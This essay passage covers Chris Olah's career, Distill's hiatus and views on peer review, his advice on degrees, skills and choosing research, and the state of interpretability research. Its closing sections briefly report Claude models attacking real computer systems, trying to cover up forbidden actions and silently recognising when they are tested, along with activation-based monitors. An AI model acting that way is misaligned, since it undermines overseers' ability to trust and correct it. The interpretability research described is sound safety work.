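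Oderinwale says each article needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist, and partly blames the journal for not making its methods easy to copy. Better templates and reusable diagrams would reduce the work, and grants could pay for the rest. This fits Olah's own diagnosis. If effort is the obstacle, paying someone to help with the diagrams should do more than giving the author credit afterwards.

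### The discussion article

Olah still thought Distill had shown people what a good explanation could look like. It had also given him and his colleagues enough credibility to experiment with scientific publishing itself. One experiment was the thread, a series of short articles that build on one another, such as the circuits work on the inside of a neural network. (The transcript has "spreads", which is almost certainly a mishearing of "threads".)

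Another experiment began with a paper that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues released on 6 May 2019, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes exploit real patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the right answer in ordinary data. They trained a network on adversarial examples and found that it could then recognise normal images.

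Distill invited researchers to comment on the paper publicly in short papers. Olah edited the comments and ran the exchange, and the original authors replied to each one. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) contains six comments with the replies and appeared three months after the paper. Goh and another commenter, Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each rebuilt the experiment independently and got the same result. Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that taught a network nothing about real images, so at least some adversarial examples are just bugs. The original authors welcomed this as support for their account, since they expected only examples based on real patterns to carry over to other networks.

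Some commenters spent weeks on this, though Olah told Wiblin he remembered it as months. Few ordinary reviewers do as much, but the paper was already famous, and the commenters got a publication out of it. The editors hoped to run more discussions of this kind, but the contents list shows only one.

### The case against review by journals

This experience led the editors to doubt that journals were the best way to filter out bad work, catch errors and give junior researchers feedback, though they accepted that peer review can do all three. A few papers, such as those about COVID, can mislead the public, but for each of these there are thousands read only by a handful of specialists, the same people journals ask to review them. The editors wanted reviewers to concentrate on important or controversial papers.

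The editors also thought incentives were better when authors sought feedback themselves than in journal review. Authors who ask colleagues for comments have every reason to get them quickly, and the colleagues try to help someone they know. In journal review, the authors have the most at stake but the least control, and the reviewers are overworked. The editors therefore expected self-publication, where authors put work online without a journal or conference, to suit most papers.

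Informal review works best for people who have expert colleagues willing to read their drafts. A newcomer without them may get no review, and the editors said only that they hoped, in general terms, to find better ways to help. It is also hard to know whether a paper needs careful review until somebody has read it carefully.

### Self-publication since 2021

Distill remains on indefinite hiatus and accepts no submissions. It published two introductions to graph neural networks after announcing the hiatus, then stopped. The editors had worried that the journal's existence might be discouraging someone else from starting a better one. Oderinwale found no successor in April 2025, and none seems to have appeared since, which suggests that Distill was not what prevented others from starting one.

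The forecast has largely held in Olah's field. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work on a website called the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team explains there that it would once have submitted to Distill, but now follows the researcher David Ha, who builds separate websites for his projects. The site was still active in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented early results and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Distill's editors had worried in 2018 that their standards discouraged people from sharing such early work.

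But this is one company's site, and in 2017 Olah had wanted a journal partly because such sites exclude outsiders. A student with a new web page also can't count on readers as a well-known laboratory can. Many researchers still want a conference's approval, as the rush of submissions to STOC shows. They often also post their papers online, so self-publication has mostly added to formal review without replacing it.

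The machine learning conference ICLR runs the closest thing to a successor, a track for blog posts that explain or criticise existing research. The 2026 round was the fifth, according to ICLR's *Call For Blogposts*, and contributors could present accepted posts at the conference, as ICLR's *BlogTrack 2026* shows. ICLR's *A more open process* gives contributors a sample file named after Distill. But ICLR's 2026 guidelines explicitly reject Distill's standard of 100 hours or more and ask for ideas and clear writing rather than elaborate visuals. The track offers the academic credit that Distill promised, for much less work. Its survival suggests that a venue can help after all if the articles take little enough work to write, although some contributors would probably have written their posts anyway.

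AI may now reduce the work of making more elaborate explanations. *Review and Analysis of Scientific Paper Embellishments* (2026) describes adding small graphics to the text of a paper. Language models helped with the code when the instructions were specific enough, but the authors still spent a lot of time deciding what to illustrate and designing the graphics.

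## Olah's advice on degrees, skills and choosing research

In the 2021 episode, Olah told Wiblin that almost everyone who asks him whether to go to university should go. That may be the question people email him most often, and he wrote an essay about it on his website in May 2020. 80,000 Hours asks on the episode's page whether it would be foolhardy for other people to copy him, and his answer is mostly yes, although the episode's title makes him sound like an advocate of skipping university.

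### Going without a degree

Olah's reason is that most people need someone else to make them work. A university sets deadlines and exams. A person who leaves has to work hard for years without them, and he thinks people often can't.

Olah's test for taking a year or more away from university is whether someone has already carried out a large project of their own, out of self-motivation. He thinks those who have will probably do well, provided they can support themselves. He bases this on the other Thiel fellows. Many of those who thrived had done big personal projects in software or science, and some had finished a degree before they were 20. This is thin evidence, since the fellowship presumably favoured applicants with such projects, and Olah will have seen few fellows without one. But the test has the merit of relying on what a person has done rather than how motivated they feel, and a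 student can try it without leaving university.

Wiblin wondered whether this route only suits the very talented. Olah guessed that self-motivation matters most, but said he wasn't well placed to advise people very different from himself.

Olah thinks people underrate how hard it is to immigrate without a degree. Almost all US visas require one, and the main exception he knows of is his own, for an "alien of extraordinary ability". That visa requires a record of achievement, so it is little help to someone just starting out. He also missed the easiest time in life to make friends, and says he did not understand how much he would lose by that. Later, when he tried to get to know PhD students about his own age, some called him "Dr. Olah" and asked to be his interns.

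Olah thinks the Thiel Fellowship's endorsement helped him more than its money, because it won over the adults in his life. Wiblin compared this to the way a degree signals that its holder is responsible. Olah partly agreed, but he was thinking less of employers than of people who cared about him and were frightened by what he was doing. The fellowship is a much rarer credential than the degree he went without, so his career is weak evidence about how someone with neither would do.

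He is more relaxed about doctorates. When people ask him whether to do a PhD or join a company's laboratory, he tells them to compare the particular groups they could join by how much they would learn from the people there and how good the group is as a place to do research. For some people the better choice will be a university, because they will get more mentoring there.

Olah thinks most machine learning institutions care mainly about results, and one university even encouraged him to apply for a professorship. He doesn't extend this to fields like law, which nobody can practise without credentials, or medicine, where he would be nervous about a doctor who had no medical degree.

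### Combinations of skills

Wiblin asked what other people could learn from Olah's unusual career. The most useful lesson Olah has drawn from it is about what he calls the Pareto frontier of skills. A person is on the frontier for a given combination of skills if nobody else beats them at every skill in it. Olah had skills in both art and machine learning. Neither was exceptional, but he thinks that for a while he may have been the best in the world at the two together.

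A made-up example shows why this is easier than being the best at one thing. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, and being good at one skill doesn't affect the chance of being good at another. Then 1,000 researchers are in the top tenth for any one skill, 100 are in the top tenth for two given skills, and 10 for three. There are also many combinations to choose from, as Wiblin pointed out. Twenty skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

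Most of those combinations are worthless, however. If the list of skills is long enough, almost everybody is on the frontier, because hardly anyone is worse than some other person at every skill. Olah acknowledges that being on the frontier means little unless the combination is useful, and adds that choosing which skills to develop takes taste.

Wiblin worried that people with mixed skills struggle to find a place in any discipline, like a philosopher of economics whom neither department wants. Olah replied that he drew his diagrams to solve a problem machine learning researchers had, so he had not been doing interdisciplinary work. An unusual mix of skills is less risky when the result is clearly useful to one existing field.

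His other example, which he got from Nielsen, is the physicist Richard Feynman, who solved integrals that had defeated his colleagues. Olah warned that he might get the details slightly wrong, and he mentions fractional calculus when the trick Feynman described in his memoirs was differentiating under the integral sign, which he had learned from an old textbook. The mistake doesn't affect Olah's point that Feynman's methods were no better than his colleagues', only different from the ones they had already tried.

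Olah recommends combining technical skill with managing people, communication or web development. He thinks scientists rely too much on summary statistics because these are easy to plot, and that those who can build interactive tools notice things in their data that others miss. Distill could not find enough authors with the same combination of skills, which supports Olah's claim that it is scarce. But this also shows that few institutions may be willing to pay for a scarce combination. Olah had a job at Google while he wrote his explanations.

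### Taste and technique

Olah divides research ability into taste, the ability to choose good problems and good ways of approaching them, and technique, the skill of carrying out the work. Technique is easy to see in a chemist handling glassware but harder in a machine learning researcher, for whom it includes training models, running programs across many computers and even using a code editor well.

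Olah thinks research taste is harder to learn because the feedback is so slow. A researcher may have to finish a whole project to find out whether it was worth starting. The exercise he considers most useful is to list problems that might be important and ask someone else, ideally a mentor, to rate each from one to ten. The ratings take only minutes, and when the researcher disagrees with one, they can argue about it or do the experiment. He also suggests reading the history of science and writing about why particular problems matter.

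However, a student who learns to predict the mentor's ratings learns the mentor's taste, including its mistakes. A mentor with conventional views will give low ratings to the kind of neglected problem that Olah likes to work on. The exercise therefore depends on the student following up some of the disagreements with the mentor.

Olah recommends learning technique through pair programming, in which two people work on the same code together. Much of what a good programmer does is hard to put into words, but a partner picks it up by watching. Wiblin observed that people who work with their hands see each other's methods all day, while office workers rarely look at one another's screens. Olah agreed and mentioned Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, two of Google's most influential engineers, who are famous for programming as a pair.

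### Cold emails

Olah had no university to introduce him to researchers, so he wrote to them himself. He now receives many emails from strangers and calls 99 percent of them terrible. Some senders ask him to do their homework. A polite request for half an hour's advice on getting into machine learning is better, but still unlikely to get a reply. Because most emails are so bad, he says, it is not hard to write the best one a researcher receives in a given week.

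Olah advises people to identify someone they would be excited to work with, preferably someone a little less famous, and to read that person's work closely. He read five of the recipient's papers before writing some of his own most effective emails. The emails were only a few paragraphs long and did not show off this reading, though he thinks it was apparent. He spent a week on several of these emails.

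Olah's advice on emailing researchers is probably his best supported, because he knows what worked for him and also sees the emails that fail. But a good email was convincing partly because it took a lot of work to write. A chatbot can now read five papers and write an informed question about them in a minute, so a well-informed email is weaker evidence of real interest than it was in 2021. A sender could still show that interest by doing something with the research, such as repeating one of its experiments.

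### Research as a market

Olah's last piece of advice is to think of researchers as investors in research ideas. One strategy is to work on something everybody agrees is important and bring the result forward by a week or a month, which he considers valuable. He usually prefers a second strategy, which is to try to beat the market by working on something most of the community undervalues.

Suppose a discovery is worth the same amount every month once someone makes it. A researcher in a crowded area who is certain to make it one month before anyone else adds one month of value. In an area nobody else would enter for five years, an equally valuable discovery adds 60 months of value. On average, the neglected area is better if the chance of success there is above one in 60.

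The example leaves out Wiblin's point that an area may be empty because the problem is too hard or doesn't matter. Olah therefore thinks a researcher needs some reason to expect to do better than the market. They may care about something that others don't, such as safety or animal welfare, or have an insight that few people share yet.

Olah's own insight was that people could really understand neural networks if they put in enough effort. He called this "a big bet" that most people were not making. When Wiblin asked whether he had struck gold, Olah said he thought so, but that the jury was "still a little out".

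Olah's choice fits the market theory, but the theory doesn't fully explain why he made it. He told Wiblin that he got hooked at 19 on the question of what goes on inside neural networks and couldn't get it out of his head. A commenter on Google DeepMind's 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends choosing research this way, arguing that curiosity often drives important science and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would change the world.

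### What became of the bet

Olah was right that the field undervalued interpretability. Few people at Google Brain thought about it when he arrived. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed what remained to be done, with co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several smaller organisations. Interpretability is still a small field, but according to the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full time on one practical branch of it alone.

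The harder part of the bet, that people could understand a whole network, has not succeeded so far. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could make measurable progress on. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could detect when it was being tested. Adding a chosen pattern to that model's internal signals had worked better than more complex methods.

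Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year, and Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team now spends much of its time on investigations. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and finding out why often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that provides some of the tools for this. A model's activations are the numbers its neurons produce while processing an input. One copy of the model learns to describe a set of activations in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried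 much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They confirmed their findings by other means.

Looking inside a network has become useful for safety, as Olah hoped. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, although they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. These tools don't meet Olah's own standard of understanding, which is being able to write part of a network by hand. They describe what a model is representing at one moment, but not the procedure that produced it.

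Nick Cammarata, who wrote *Zoom In* with Olah, now thinks the field gave up too early on reading neurons directly. Early researchers kept finding individual neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network without enough neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated ideas. That would mean nobody could read the neurons directly, so researchers first trained second models to separate the ideas.

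In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the evidence. The best-known example was a circuit he and Olah found in 2019, in which a network seemed to hide a car detector among dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network reads the hidden car back out, and that he has never seen a second such circuit. When he retrained the same image model with ordinary design improvements, without making it larger or changing its data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 percent.

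He finds something similar in language models. Counting a neuron's positive and negative responses as separate cases, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of those he examined in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main function and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. Many of the functions that seem unrelated developed from one another. One neuron first responded to the letter pair "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

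Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on how much he counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, give the hypothesis some practical support. They used selected neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the wider work on neurons but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

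Even if Cammarata is right, researchers who know what each neuron detects would still have to explain how an enormous number of neurons work together. But his results make Olah's original bet look better than it did a year ago, and they are a good reason not to treat the two laboratories' change of direction as proof that the bet failed.

Olah would have gained something even if his bet had failed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the skills, tools and tastes of DeepMind's researchers transferred well to neglected problems outside their old subject. Karnofsky had told Olah much the same about 3D printing.

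### Following the advice now

Olah's advice comes mostly from one successful career, his own. Other people surely left university, learned two unrelated skills and spent a week on an email to a famous professor without success, but podcasts seldom interview them. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours replayed three of Olah's answers in *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work*, a collection of career advice from past guests. In the same collection, Karnofsky says that justified beliefs about careers are very hard to come by, and that he mostly looks at people who are doing great things and asks how they got there. This method can't show how many others did the same things and failed.

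Olah says openly that he was lucky to find a mentor like Nielsen and to join a small field just before it grew. A beginner in 2026 can't repeat that timing, but organised programmes now offer some of what Olah had to find for himself. The Anthropic Fellows Program gives newcomers a research project at the company, and Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons came out of it. Another fellow, Kola Ayonrinde, led a project with Lindsey that improved a tool for reading out the concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning. Anthropic published that work in October 2026. MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, is listed as an affiliation in Sharkey and colleagues' paper.

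Such programmes combine a mentor with an outside endorsement, the two things that helped Olah most. Beginners can apply to them instead of writing to strangers, which makes his advice about cold emails less essential. These examples show that newcomers can publish research this way, but not how many of them lack a degree. Someone without one will probably still need results that are convincing without credentials, and may still have trouble with visas.

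The skills Olah recommended are also changing in value. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so being able to program an interactive diagram is less rare than when he started, but deciding what it should show is still hard. Technique matters less where an AI agent can carry out the experiment. Pair programming teaches less when neither partner types the code, though a beginner can still learn from watching an expert direct the agents and check their output.

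Research taste should become more valuable as experiments get easier to run, because researchers will have more of them to choose among. It may also become easier to learn. Olah wanted a mentor's ratings of research ideas because finishing a project took so long, but a researcher whose agents finish one in a day can find out directly whether the idea was good.

AI agents already do part of the work in interpretability. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent help choose their neurons, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with the new method were better than others at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But the method's training rewards descriptions from which the activations can be rebuilt, and does not directly reward true ones. Someone has to notice when a fluent explanation of a network is wrong, which takes the close knowledge of neurons and weights that Olah spent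 his career acquiring.
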